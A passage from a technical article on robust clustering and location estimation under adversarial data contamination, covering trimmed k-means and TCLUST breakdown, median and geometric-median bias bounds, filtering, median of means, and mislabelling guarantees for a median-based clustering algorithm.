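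Limiting the clusters' shapes also matters for robustness, because without a limit, trimming can fail against a single outlier. Gallegos and Ritter give an example with seven points, two clusters and one discard, in which an adversary moves one point far away, almost in line with two genuine ones. If shapes are not limited, these three points form a long, thin cluster that fits so well that the method keeps the remote point and discards a genuine one.

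*On the breakdown behavior of TCLUST clustering procedure* (Ruwet, García-Escudero and colleagues, 2013) shows that, with the limit in place, TCLUST resists a share of contamination equal to the trimming rate α if the data are well enough clustered. An earlier presentation, *The breakdown behavior of the TCLUST procedure* (Ruwet, 2011), shows that TCLUST withstands ⌊αn⌋ outliers added to n genuine points. For n = 1,000 and α = 10 per cent, that is 100 outliers, or 9.1 per cent of the enlarged data set. But this result assumes that the outliers are far from one another as well as from the clusters, and an adversary would prefer to put them together.

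No choice of α can overcome the limit set by the smallest cluster. Suppose the real clusters have 500, 300 and 50 points, and an adversary adds a tight group of 50 points far away. There are now four groups for three centres, and nothing in the data shows that the planted group is less genuine than the real cluster of 50. If the planted group is tighter, there is even more reason to give it a centre. García-Escudero and colleagues conclude that one can't hope for a breakdown point above the smallest cluster's share of the data.

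If the adversary replaces points, the limit is half that share. Moving 25 points out of the cluster of 50 leaves 25 genuine points against 25 planted ones, so changing less than 3 per cent of the 850 points can be enough. By comparison, the median of a single batch tolerates the replacement of almost half its points.

### What trimming costs

The analyst has to choose α before knowing how many points are bad. If α is too small, some bad points stay in the data. Gallegos and Ritter clustered 660 Roman tiles by chemical composition to find out how many clay pits the tiles came from, and discarded 10 per cent of them. Six clusters fitted best, but a plot showed two distant tiles assigned to a cluster they didn't fit, so Gallegos and Ritter concluded that they had assumed too few outliers.

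If α is too large, the method discards genuine data, possibly an entire small cluster. García-Escudero and colleagues applied TCLUST to measurements of 100 genuine and 100 forged Swiss banknotes, with two clusters and α = 8 per cent, so the method discarded 16 notes. Fifteen of these were forgeries with a clearly different pattern from the other forgeries. This might suit an analyst looking for two main groups, but an analyst tracing forgers would have lost a third group. García-Escudero and colleagues advise keeping α below the size of the smallest cluster of interest.

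Ruwet describes a tool for choosing k and α that plots the best value of the TCLUST objective against α for several values of k. The analyst looks for the smallest k at which adding another cluster brings almost no improvement, except perhaps at very small α, and then for the smallest α from which this remains true. But García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues stress in *Exploring the Number of Groups in Robust Model-Based Clustering* that the answer depends on what the analyst counts as noise and how much the clusters may differ in spread.

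Trimming is also computationally demanding. There are about 37 quadrillion ways to choose ten discards from 210 points, and each leaves a clustering problem to solve. Gallegos and Ritter (2005), in *A Robust Method for Cluster Analysis*, call exact optimisation of their trimmed criterion infeasible except for small data sets. Analysts therefore use iterative algorithms like the one above, which can stop at a poor solution, while the breakdown theorems describe the best one.

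The worked example contains such a trap. Suppose one poisoned point is at −500, trimmed k-means may discard two of the 201 points, and the starting centres are at −500 and 10. The poisoned point is at distance zero from its centre, while the genuine points at 0 are 10 away from theirs, so the algorithm discards two genuine points and keeps the poisoned one. The other centre then moves to about 5.05. The points at 0 are still the farthest from a centre, so the algorithm stops.

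This solution has a sum of about 4,950, and the correct one has a sum of zero. Repeated random starts therefore help trimmed k-means here, whereas with ordinary k-means at the same distance they made the captured solution more likely to be selected. However, they don't guarantee that any start will find the best solution. *A General Theory for Robust Clustering via Trimmed Mean* (2024) proves bounds on mislabelling for an iterative method with adversarial outliers, but it needs sufficiently good starting centres.

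### Comparing groupings instead of centres

Some researchers consider breakdown points too strict a test for clustering. The universal version takes the worst case over all data sets. Gallegos and Ritter call it pessimistic because a single data set with a very special set of replacements is enough to make a method fail. Georgogiannis attributes the low count of two to the definition rather than to robust k-means. García-Escudero and Gordaliza point out that, for any method that estimates centres, some data sets are so unstable that one remote point will eventually attract a centre. If k − 1 clusters fit the data nearly as well as k, using the spare centre for the outlier may not be wrong.

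The objection is valid against a count taken over all possible data sets, but it doesn't help k-means or k-medoids, because one bad point is enough to break them on every data set, including ones with perfectly clear clusters.

Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, treats robustness as a property of each cluster as well as of the method. A cluster is dissolved if its Jaccard similarity with every cluster in the new clustering is at most one half. The dissolution point of a cluster C is the smallest fraction g/(|C| + g) for which g added points can dissolve it. In an example from Ruwet's presentation, a cluster of ten points is split 6, 4 and 0 among three new clusters. Its Jaccard similarities with them are 6/18, 4/23 and 0, so it is dissolved.

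Under this measure, displacement does no harm if the labels stay the same, but capture still does. When one remote point forces two clusters of 100 points to merge, each makes up exactly half of the merged cluster, so both dissolve. Each cluster therefore has a dissolution point of 1/101 under both k-means and k-medians. Hennig's results were negative for k-means and k-medoids, but positive for trimmed k-means when the clusters are clear enough.

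Ruwet outlines why some unnecessary trimming of clean data helps protect TCLUST against poison. Suppose the method, run on the clean data, discards at least g genuine points that its clusters fit reasonably well. If an adversary then adds g outliers, the method can discard them instead and put those genuine points back in clusters without worsening the fit much. A cluster with more than g points therefore survives.

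Hennig's other criterion, isolation robustness, requires that a limited number of added points can't merge clusters separated by an arbitrarily wide gap. García-Escudero and colleagues report his argument that no method with a fixed k can satisfy it, because a wrong k makes the grouping unstable however wide the gaps are. Ruwet notes that TCLUST doesn't meet the criterion when k and α are fixed, but does if the analyst chooses them again after the points are added.

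Ben-David and Haghtalab (2014), in *Clustering in the Presence of Background Noise*, use a different comparison. They run an ordinary algorithm on the clean data and a modified one, with an extra bin for noise, on the contaminated data. They then compare how the two runs group each pair of genuine points, as Biggio and colleagues do, and measure how much farther the genuine points end up from their centres.

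Their modification replaces every distance d with min(d, δ), and points at least δ from every centre go into the noise bin. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary centre at distance δ from every point, an idea Davé had proposed in 1991. Unlike trimming, the method doesn't fix the number of discarded points in advance, but the analyst has to choose δ.

Ben-David and Haghtalab prove that this works when the genuine data lie in compact, well-separated balls and the noise is limited. For example, suppose two balls of radius r each hold half the genuine points, their centres are 10r apart, and 5 per cent of the data is noise. With unsquared distances and any δ from 5r up to 8.5r, the optimal solution groups the genuine points exactly as it would without the noise, and no genuine point ends up more than 4r farther from its centre.

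The theorem doesn't restrict where the noise lies, so it covers a tight group planted by an adversary. Each noise point can add at most δ to the total, so giving the noise a centre can reduce the total by at most δ per noise point. Leaving a real cluster without a centre increases the total by more than that if the cluster is large enough. In this example, no δ satisfies the theorem's condition once noise exceeds about 9 per cent of the data. Even when the clusters are very far apart, there must be fewer noise points than points in the smallest cluster.

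The guarantee applies to the optimal solution, which can be hard to find. *Provably noise-robust k-means clustering* (Kushagra, Yu and Ben-David, 2017) studies a related method that uses regularisation to make k-means robust to noise, and proves that optimising the regularised objective is NP-hard even with a single cluster.

Georgogiannis adapted Ben-David and Haghtalab's theorem to robust k-means and illustrated it with a second simulation of two spherical clusters of 150 points each, plus 150 outliers. Both robust and trimmed k-means performed very well, but the theorem can't explain this result, because its condition leaves no valid λ when there are as many outliers as points in each cluster. The methods more likely succeeded because the outliers were scattered uniformly through ten dimensions and so formed no tight group that could capture a centre.

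## Error bounds for the median of a single poisoned cluster

Poison that fails to capture a centre can still displace it. We can study displacement alone by considering a single cluster whose members are known. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, use the maximum bias, which is the largest displacement that a share ε of poison can cause when there is so much data that random error no longer matters. The breakdown point is the value of ε at which the maximum bias becomes infinite, so the maximum bias also measures the finite shifts caused by smaller shares of poison, which the breakdown point leaves out.

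### The shift in one dimension

Suppose the genuine points follow a normal distribution with centre 0 and spread σ, and a share ε of all the points is poison. The adversary moves the median farthest by putting all the poison on one side, say the right. The median b then has half of all the data to its left, and all of that half is genuine, so

(1 − ε)Φ(b/σ) = 1/2

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Solving for b gives

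b = σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

If 10 per cent of the points are poisoned, 55.6 per cent (50/90) of the genuine points must lie to the left of the median, which puts it at 0.14σ.

| Share of poison | Shift of the median |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013σ |
| 10% | 0.14σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ |
| 49% | 2.06σ |
| 49.9% | 2.88σ |

For small ε, the median shifts by about √(π/2)εσ, or 1.25εσ, a result also found in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017). As ε approaches one half, the median's breakdown point, the shift rises ever more steeply and without limit. But it stays moderate until there are almost as many poisoned points as genuine ones, and the median is still within 3σ of the true value when 49.9 per cent of the data is poisoned. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) proves that with q poisoned points among N, the error is at most of order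 σ√(log(eN/(N − 2q))).

If ten per cent of the data is poison at a distance R from the centre, it moves the mean by 0.1R. This is less than the shift in the median if R is below 1.4σ.

An adversary who replaces points shifts the median almost twice as far as one who adds them. Moving the lowest 10 per cent of the genuine points to the far right shifts the median by 0.25σ, to the 60th percentile of the genuine data.

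When poison is added to genuine data, no estimator of location has a smaller worst-case error than the median. Huber proved this in 1964 for estimators that shift along with the data, and Loh's *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) gives a short proof using data that fit more than one true centre. We start with the bell curve of the genuine 90 per cent, centred at 0, cut it at b = 0.14σ, and replace everything to the right of b with the mirror image of the left side. The new curve is nowhere lower than the old one, so the data could be 90 per cent genuine points centred at 0 plus 10 per cent poison. But the new curve is symmetric about b, so the data could equally be 90 per cent genuine points centred at 2b plus 10 per cent poison. Any estimate is at least b away from one of these two centres. Most of the poison lies within about 2σ of the true centre, among the genuine points, so looking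 for remote points would not reveal it.

A finite sample adds random error. The median of N normal points has a standard error of about 1.25σ/√N. This equals the bias when ε = 1/√N, or √N poisoned points: 10 in a sample of 100, and 100 in a sample of 10,000. Beyond that number, poison is the larger source of error. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the bias if the adversary poisons the same share of it.

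### Poison in a corner

An adversary can shift all d coordinates of the coordinatewise median at once by placing the poison far out at (R, R, …, R). Each coordinate of the median then moves by b, so the median moves a total distance of b√d. With 10 per cent poison, this distance is 1.4σ in 100 dimensions and 14σ in 10,000. Clusters in higher dimensions must therefore lie farther apart to withstand the same share of poison.

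Poison at the corner can do its full damage from deep inside the cluster. It only has to lie beyond 0.14σ in a coordinate to shift the median by the full 0.14σ in that coordinate. Poisoned points at 0.2σ in each of 100 coordinates are 2σ from the centre, while a typical genuine point is about 10σ away, because its squared distance is the sum of 100 terms that average σ².

If the poison lies at σ in every coordinate, it is 10σ from the centre, like the genuine points. It then moves the mean by 0.1σ per coordinate, or σ in total, and the coordinatewise median by 1.4σ. The median moves less than the mean only when the poison is more than 14σ from the centre. Kamath notes that discarding every point far from most of the data and averaging the rest is simpler and has an error of the same order as both kinds of median. Any remaining poison is at most on the order of σ√d from the centre, so it can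 move the average by only about εσ√d.

Poison along a single axis is much less effective because it shifts only one coordinate of the median. The total displacement stays at 0.14σ regardless of the number of dimensions, so an adversary who knows the axes will avoid that direction.

### The geometric median

The displacement of the geometric median also grows with √d. At the geometric median, the unit vectors pointing towards the data points average to zero. Each vector has the same length however far away its point is, so poison that lies far away in one direction contributes a vector of length ε to this average.

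To balance this, the estimate has to move until the genuine points pull back equally hard. In many dimensions they do so weakly. A genuine point lies about σ√d from the centre, in a direction nearly at right angles to the displacement, so most of its pull is sideways. If the estimate has moved by D, the backward part of an average genuine pull is about D/√(dσ² + D²). The pulls balance when

(1 − ε)D/√(dσ² + D²) = ε

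which gives D = σ√d × ε/√(1 − 2ε). With 10 per cent poison in 100 dimensions, D is about 1.1σ, or 80 per cent of the coordinatewise median's worst case. Here the adversary can choose any direction, because a round cluster has no weak axis.

*RoPoLL* (2026) gives a slightly simpler expression, εσ√d/(1 − ε), which is almost the same for small ε. In its simulation, with 30 per cent of the five-dimensional data at one distant point, the geometric median's error settled near the predicted value as the sample grew. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) gives a matching lower bound, showing that an adversary can almost always force an error of order ε√d if the normal sample is large enough.

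These formulas assume normal data. A weaker bound in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) needs no assumption about the shape of the cluster, and its proof is short. Take n genuine and q poisoned points, with q < n, and let rᵢ be the distance of point i from the mean of the genuine points. If the geometric median is at distance D from that mean, the triangle inequality puts each genuine point at least D − rᵢ from the geometric median, and each poisoned point at least rᵢ − D from it. The geometric median has the smallest possible sum of distances, so its sum can't exceed the sum at the genuine mean:

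Σ genuine (D − rᵢ) + Σ poisoned (rᵢ − D) ≤ Σ genuine rᵢ + Σ poisoned rᵢ

The distances of the poisoned points cancel, which leaves

D ≤ (2n/(n − q)) × (average distance of the genuine points from their mean)

With 90 genuine and 10 poisoned points, the factor is 2.25. For a normal cluster in 100 dimensions, that allows a displacement of about 22σ, twenty times the actual worst case for a large sample. The bound is loose because it must also hold for lopsided clusters, whose geometric median can be far from their mean even without poison.

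### What filtering gains in high dimensions

The Tukey median avoids an error that grows with √d. It is the point that maximizes the smallest number of data points in any half-space containing it. For normal data in any dimension d ≥ 2, its maximum bias is σΦ⁻¹((1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε))), or 0.28σ at 10 per cent poison. Its breakdown point is lower, at one third.

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) compares how many outliers two estimators can tolerate before the error from poisoning exceeds the random error. For N points in d dimensions, the limit is of order √N for the coordinatewise median and √(dN) for the Tukey median. With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, these limits are 100 and 1,000 outliers, ignoring constants.

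But finding the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, and Loh gives a running time of order N^(d − 1) for N points in d dimensions. With 100 points, that is about 100 million operations in five dimensions and 10¹⁸ in ten. According to Kamath, every method known before 2016 either took time exponential in the dimension or had an error that grew as a power of the dimension.

Filtering estimators avoid both problems. They work because poison can't move the mean far without also increasing the variance in some direction. Suppose the poison sits at σ in each of 100 coordinates. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* stresses that such outliers can't be identified one by one. In this example, they are about as far from the centre as genuine points are. But along the diagonal from the centre to the poison, all the poison sits at 10σ, while the genuine points are spread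 around 0 with standard deviation σ. The variance in that direction is therefore 9.9σ² instead of σ².

A filter computes the mean and covariance matrix and finds the direction of greatest variance. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would show, the filter returns the mean. Otherwise, in the version Loh describes, it scores each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. It then reduces each point's weight in proportion to its score, giving the highest-scoring point a weight of zero, and repeats the calculation.

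In the example, the contaminated mean is at σ along the diagonal, so each poisoned point has a score of 81σ² and genuine points have an average score of 2σ². One round removes all the poison and only about 2.5 per cent of the genuine weight.

Against a cleverer adversary, a filter can achieve an error of order σε√(log(1/ε)) on normally distributed data in any dimension. To do so, it needs more data than a median, and it must be given the spread of the genuine points, which is usually unknown in clustering. If we know only an upper bound on the variance, the best possible error rises to order σ√ε.

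The sample must also contain at least about d log d points. With only 100 clean points in 100 dimensions, the largest variance in any direction is nearly 4σ² by chance, so a filter can't treat moderately high variance in one direction as evidence of poison. Each round of filtering also requires finding the direction of largest variance in d dimensions, which takes longer than computing a mean.

### The price on clean data

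On clean normal data, the mean of n points has variance σ²/n. The median's variance is about 1/(4nf²), where f is the height of the density at the centre. For a normal distribution f = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the median's variance is about πσ²/(2n). Its efficiency relative to the mean is therefore 2/π, or about 64 per cent, so a median of 100 points is about as accurate as a mean of 64.

This loss does not fade with dimension for the coordinatewise median, because each coordinate loses the same 36 per cent. For the geometric median of a round normal cluster, the large-sample formula gives an efficiency of

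(2/d) × [Γ((d + 1)/2)/Γ(d/2)]²

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This equals 2/π for d = 1 and approaches 1 as d grows. The geometric median is a weighted mean in which each point's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the estimate. In many dimensions, nearly all the genuine points are about equally far from the centre, so their weights are almost equal. This explains why the geometric median nearly matched the mean on the 100-dimensional Gaussian data in *Location Estimators*.

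| Dimensions | Shift at 10% poison, coordinatewise | Shift at 10% poison, geometric | Efficiency, coordinatewise | Efficiency, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14σ | 0.14σ | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.20σ | 0.18σ | 64% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.44σ | 0.36σ | 64% | 95% |
| 100 | 1.4σ | 1.1σ | 64% | 99.5% |

Whether the protection is worth its price depends on how far away the poison is. Suppose a cluster has 100 clean points and one poisoned point at distance R on a line. The mean's expected squared error is the sum of its variance and its squared displacement:

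(100σ² + R²)/101²

Without the displacement caused by the poisoned point, the mean's expected squared error would be about 0.0098σ². The median's is about 0.0158σ² once the poisoned point is well to one side. The two errors are equal when the poisoned point is at a distance R ≈ 7.8σ. At 20σ the mean's error is about three times the median's, but at 3σ the mean is clearly better.

With ten poisoned points together instead of one, the median already beats the mean when they are more than about 1.7σ away. As the dimension rises, the poison must be farther away for the coordinatewise median to beat the mean, because the median is less efficient in every coordinate. In 100 dimensions, a single poisoned point in a corner must be about 78σ away.

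An analyst can also accept more bias than the median's in exchange for higher efficiency. Martin and Zamar (1993), in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*, looked for the estimator with the smallest maximum bias at a given efficiency. They found that raising the efficiency from the median's 64 per cent to between 90 and 95 per cent adds relatively little bias. For example, minimising Huber's loss with its usual threshold of 1.345σ gives 95 per cent efficiency, and 10 per cent poison then moves the estimate by about 0.18σ, compared with 0.14σ for the median. Unlike the median, this estimator needs an estimate of σ to set the threshold.

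Skew is another source of error, because the median of a skewed cluster estimates a different point from the mean. An exponential distribution with σ = 1 has mean 1 and median 0.69. In 100 dimensions, if the coordinates are independent and each has this distribution, the coordinatewise median is 3.1σ from the mean even without poison, more than twice the shift that 10 per cent poison causes in a normal cluster. The geometric median largely avoids this error too. *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of skewed distributions, the geometric median's distance from the mean falls in proportion to 1/√d. The formula gives about 0.1σ for the 100-dimensional exponential example.

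### Median of means

Median of means is designed to estimate the mean even when the data are skewed or heavy-tailed. It divides the data at random into blocks of equal size, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. It equals the mean when there is only one block and the median when each block contains one point. Some clustering algorithms use it to compute their centres.

Averaging points in groups before taking the median makes skewed data more symmetric. For the exponential distribution, the median of four-point averages is 0.08σ from the mean, compared with 0.31σ for single points.

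Taking the median of block averages also protects against heavy tails. In Loh's version of the standard proof, each block average of m points is within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4, as long as the variance is finite. The final estimate can miss by more than this only if at least half the blocks do, and the chance of that falls exponentially as the number of blocks grows. With 8 log(1/δ) blocks, it is at most δ. For a δ of one in a million, that is 111 blocks. With about 10,000 points, the guaranteed error is 0.21σ, while the corresponding general guarantee for the mean is 10σ.

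Poison causes more trouble because one poisoned point spoils a whole block. In a block of four, a poisoned point at distance R moves the average by about R/4, and the three genuine points can't offset that shift. So q poisoned points can spoil up to q blocks, and the number of blocks must exceed 2q to guarantee a clean majority. Ten poisoned points among 100 require at least 21 blocks, so the average block must have fewer than five points. If the analyst uses ten blocks of ten instead, the poisoned points fall in about 6.7 blocks on average, which is usually enough to ruin the estimate.

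Even with enough blocks, median of means can be worse than the plain median. If 10 per cent of the data is poison placed far to the right, and the data is split into 25 blocks of four points, about 35 per cent of the blocks contain poison on average. The clean block averages have a spread of σ/2, but the median of the blocks moves by about 0.36σ, compared with 0.14σ for the median of the individual points.

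The blocks do not improve efficiency on normal data either. The block averages are also normal, so with many blocks their median is only 64 per cent as efficient as the mean. *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) also notes that median of means is not asymptotically efficient in this case.

de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, worked out when the method is nevertheless the best available. They studied one-dimensional data and an adversary who inspects the sample and replaces a share ε of it. If all we know is that the variance is finite, median of means has a bias of order σ√ε, and no estimator has a better order.

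This large error is unavoidable because an adversary can imitate or delete a genuine heavy tail. Suppose a fraction ε of the genuine points lies at a distance of about σ/√ε. These points are rare enough to keep the variance near σ², but they contribute ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε to the mean. If the adversary deletes them, the remaining data contains no trace of them. With ε = 1%, these points lie at 10σ and contribute 0.1σ to the mean.

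The method reaches the optimal order by using 2 to 2.5 times as many blocks as there are corrupted points, or more if needed for the required confidence. The proof covers contamination of up to 40 per cent, whereas de Juan and Mazuelas cite limits of 13 per cent for existing results on the trimmed mean and 36 per cent for Catoni's estimator, another robust alternative to the mean. Their theorem shows how the error depends on ε and n, but its constants are too large to predict the error in a particular data set.

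When extreme values are rarer, using the same number of blocks gives a larger error than necessary. With blocks of m points, poison contaminates a fraction of about εm of the blocks, which shifts the median of the block averages by roughly εm × σ/√m = εσ√m. Any remaining skewness in the block averages adds an error of order σ/m. Larger blocks increase the first error and reduce the second. The two balance when m is about ε^(−2/3), where both are of order σε^(2/3). De Juan and Mazuelas prove that, for some light-tailed distributions, no choice of block count improves on this order.

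The trimmed mean does better than median of means on such data, with an error of order σε√(log(1/ε)) when the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. At one per cent contamination, ignoring constants, the error is 0.046σ for median of means and 0.021σ for the trimmed mean. For a class of symmetric distributions that includes the normal and Student's t, median of means has an error of order σε, the best possible, if the number of blocks is a fixed share of n. An analyst therefore has to know something about the shape of the data to choose the number of blocks, an adjustment the trimmed mean doesn't need.

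*Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces each block average with a robust estimate. This can limit the damage from a single bad point in a large block, but the estimate is still unreliable if most of the block's points are poisoned.

In several dimensions, the usual version takes the geometric median of the block averages. *Sharp Concentration Bounds for Bundle-Valued Statistics on Manifolds* (2026) proves that if a fraction α > 1/2 of the block averages lies within r of the true mean, their geometric median lies within r/(2α − 1) of it. If three quarters of the block averages are that close, the error is at most 2r. But r is of order σ√(d/m), so the bound still grows as √d.

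### Computing the estimates

Computing a mean takes one pass through the data, with about nd additions for n points in d dimensions. Finding the coordinatewise median by sorting takes time of order n log n per coordinate and memory of order n. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (González Cázares and Jaramillo Gil, 2026) gives the same figures for a weighted median. Selection algorithms find the middle value in time proportional to n without a full sort, so the total time is proportional to nd, as for the mean, though each step is slower. In one dimension, median of means takes little more computation than a mean, because the final median involves only the block averages.

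The best-known iterative method for the geometric median is Weiszfeld's algorithm, which starts from a guess y and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted mean:

new y = Σ(xᵢ/‖xᵢ − y‖) / Σ(1/‖xᵢ − y‖)

In the earlier example of (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), the iteration starts from the mean at (2, 2), moves to about (1.68, 1.68), (1.52, 1.52) and (1.43, 1.43) in its first three steps, and converges to about (1.27, 1.27). Each step takes a full pass through the data. If y lands on a data point, the formula divides by zero, so an implementation needs a special rule. This matters in clustering because the starting centres are often data points.

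It is also hard to tell from the sum of distances when an algorithm for finding the geometric median should stop. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (Minsker and Strawn, 2023) gives the example of the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The geometric median of these points is the origin, where the distances add up to 4. Moving 0.1 along an axis raises the sum only to about 4.01. An algorithm that stops when the sum is within a quarter of a per cent of the minimum can therefore be off by a tenth of the cluster's radius.

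Minsker and Strawn prove that an algorithm can stop with a chosen accuracy guaranteed once the slope of the average distance is small enough. This rule works with any algorithm, but it is extremely conservative. For these four points, it guarantees an error below 0.1 only once the slope is below about 0.00000016, although the slope where the error is 0.1 is about 0.05.

Faster methods include an interior-point algorithm with stronger convergence guarantees and an online algorithm that updates the estimate as data arrive. Euclidean k-medians has to run whichever method is used once per cluster in every estimation step.

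## Guarantees for clustering with a median update

The bounds for a single cluster apply when we know which points belong to it. A clustering algorithm infers this from its centres, so a displaced centre can cause wrong labels, which can displace the centre further at the next update. Jana and colleagues' hybrid algorithm labels points by Euclidean distance, as Lloyd's algorithm does, but moves each centre to the coordinatewise median of its points. They proved that errors don't build up in this way if the clusters are far enough apart and the initialisation is good enough.

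### The mislabelling theorem

In the model, each of the n genuine points equals the true centre of its cluster plus independent noise. The noise is sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that in every direction its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The adversary sees the data and then adds q points at any distance. If the smallest genuine cluster has s points, the theorem holds for any q below s, which is about the most that any clustering method can withstand.

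The clusters must satisfy

Δ > Cσ√(dn/(s − q))

where C is an unspecified constant. The required separation grows with √d because poison can shift every coordinate of the median at once, and it grows without limit as q approaches s.

The algorithm can start from centres or from labels. Each starting centre must lie within slightly less than Δ/2 of the true centre. If the algorithm starts from labels, at least slightly more than half of the points in each real cluster must have the right label, and at least slightly more than half of the points with that label must belong to the cluster.

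From the second round onwards, the mislabelling rate is then, with high probability, at most about

exp(−Δ²/(8σ²))

The 8 in the exponent comes from the distance to the boundary between the clusters. When we know both centres, a point is misclassified if noise moves it more than Δ/2 towards the other centre. The chance that a normal variable exceeds Δ/(2σ) standard deviations is roughly exp(−(Δ/2σ)²/2), which equals exp(−Δ²/(8σ²)). Lu and Zhou proved earlier that no algorithm can improve on this exponent, even without poison.

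At Δ = 10σ, the formula gives about four mislabelled points in a million. The closest earlier guarantee against adversarial outliers that Jana and colleagues found has 33 where this formula has 8, so it gives about 5 per cent mislabelled at the same separation. That earlier guarantee also requires clusters of similar size.

### Why two rounds are enough

The proof follows the algorithm through three stages. It first assumes that every starting centre is within 0.4Δ of the true one. A genuine point with no noise is then at most 0.4Δ from the right centre and at least 0.6Δ from any other. Only genuine points with large noise get the wrong label, and their share shrinks as the separation grows. Even if all the poisoned points join one cluster, genuine points still outnumber them there because q is less than s. For example, a cluster with 100 genuine and 80 poisoned points is 56 per cent genuine.

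In the second stage, this majority keeps each coordinate of the median within the range of the genuine values. The labels depend on the noise, so the genuine points in a cluster are no longer an independent sample. The proof therefore bounds the median of every sufficiently large subset of the genuine points at once. This introduces a factor of √(n/s) into the bound on the displacement, which is why small clusters need more separation.

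By the third stage, the distance between the estimated and true centres is small compared with Δ. A genuine point now gets the wrong label only if noise moves it almost Δ/2 towards another centre, or if its noise is exceptionally large in some other direction. The first event has probability about exp(−Δ²/(8σ²)), and the second is no more likely. The new labels are more accurate than the second stage requires, so the error stays low in every later round.

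Lloyd's algorithm reaches the same exponent on clean data, but the known guarantee holds only after on the order of log n rounds. It also requires more accurate starting labels if some clusters are much farther apart than others. If the largest distance between centres is λ times the smallest, the share of wrong starting labels must be below about 1/(2λ).

Jana, Fan and Kulkarni (2024), in *A provable initialization and robust clustering method for general mixture models*, show with an example that Lloyd's algorithm can fail without any poison. In one version, three clusters of 100 points lie within 1 of −5, 5 and 150. The starting labels are right except that ten points from the third cluster carry the second cluster's label. These ten points pull the second mean to about 18, whereas a median would stay near 5. The points around 5 are then closer to the first centre than to this mean, and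 the second centre loses all its points. If the algorithm restarts that centre at a random data point, the centre lands in the third cluster a third of the time and stays there, while the first two clusters share a centre.

### How far apart the clusters must be in practice

The theorem describes what happens as the separation becomes very large, and its proof has large constants. For four clusters of 100 points in ten dimensions, with 80 poisoned points, the proof's bound on the displacement is small enough for the third stage only once Δ reaches about 1,600σ.

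The separation actually required is much smaller. By the formula for a single normal cluster, 80 poisoned points among 180 can shift the median by about 1.3σ in each coordinate, or 4.1σ in total. A separation somewhat above 8σ would therefore keep the displacement below Δ/2.

An algorithm can also match the best exponent without matching the best error rate. Suppose Δ = 10σ and poisoned data moves one of two centres σ closer to the other. The boundary moves by 0.5σ, and the error rate in the cluster it moves towards rises from 0.29 to 3.4 per million.

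A second theorem bounds the displacement itself. In each coordinate, the error is at most the distance from the true centre to the quantile ½ ± p of the noise. For a cluster of m genuine points,

p = √(3 log n/m) + q/(q + m)

plus a small term for mislabelled points. With four clusters of 10,000 points and 1,000 poisoned points, p is about 0.15 and the bound for normal noise is 0.38σ per coordinate, three times the worst case for a very large sample. With clusters of 100 and ten poisoned points, p exceeds one half and the theorem gives no bound at all.

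### Euclidean or city-block labels

City-block k-medians computes the same medians as the hybrid but labels points by city-block distance. Jana and colleagues show that with Gaussian noise this is less accurate than labelling by Euclidean distance, even when the data are not poisoned and the true centres are known. In their simulation with centres at (−5, 6) and (5, −6), they drew 500 points from each cluster 1,000 times. City-block distance mislabelled 23.3 per cent of the points, compared with 21.8 per cent for Euclidean distance.

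A point at (20, 10) is closer to the first centre in city-block distance (29 versus 31) but closer to the second in Euclidean distance (21.9 versus 25.3). Its first coordinate lies beyond both centres, on the second one's side. In city-block distance, this favours the second centre by 10, the same amount as a first coordinate of 5 would. With Gaussian noise, however, 20 is much stronger evidence for the second centre than 5 is, and squared Euclidean distance reflects this.

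Using city-block instead of Euclidean distance can change the exponent in the error rate. With centres at (0, 0) and (3, 1), the Euclidean boundary is 1.58 from each centre. The city-block boundary passes through (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the first centre, so less noise is enough to cause an error. For centres arranged roughly like this, Jana and colleagues prove that the error can be almost as high as exp(−Δ²/(10σ²)). At Δ = 10σ, this is 12 times the Euclidean rate.

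*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) raises a similar objection to city-block k-medians, which may represent clusters poorly if they are separated in a direction oblique to the axes. It uses the geometric median to replace the centres and distances with versions that don't depend on the axes.

But the limit on each coordinate's contribution helps when individual coordinates are corrupted. If a faulty sensor changes one coordinate of a genuine point from 5 to 5,000, that coordinate alone can decide the point's Euclidean label, while its effect on the city-block label stays bounded.

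*A New Perspective on Clustering* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared combinations of centres and labels. Means with city-block labels worked well when the contamination affected few coordinates and balanced out on average. Medians with Euclidean labels, the hybrid's combination, were preferable when heavy-tailed Cauchy noise affected all the coordinates. An adversary has no reason to make the contamination balance out, so the first result is weak evidence for using means against poisoned data.

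### Simulations, letters and digits

Jana and colleagues compared the hybrid with k-means and city-block k-medians on simulated data, repeating each setting 5,000 times. The data had four clusters of 100 points, with centres placed at random on a sphere of radius 5. Each algorithm started either from random data points or from the true centres.

The main experiment used ten dimensions and σ = 2, with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 added outliers from a normal distribution centred at the origin, with standard deviation 10 in each coordinate. K-means did well with few or no outliers, but its error rose as their number grew. Both median methods were less affected, and the hybrid did better than the city-block version.

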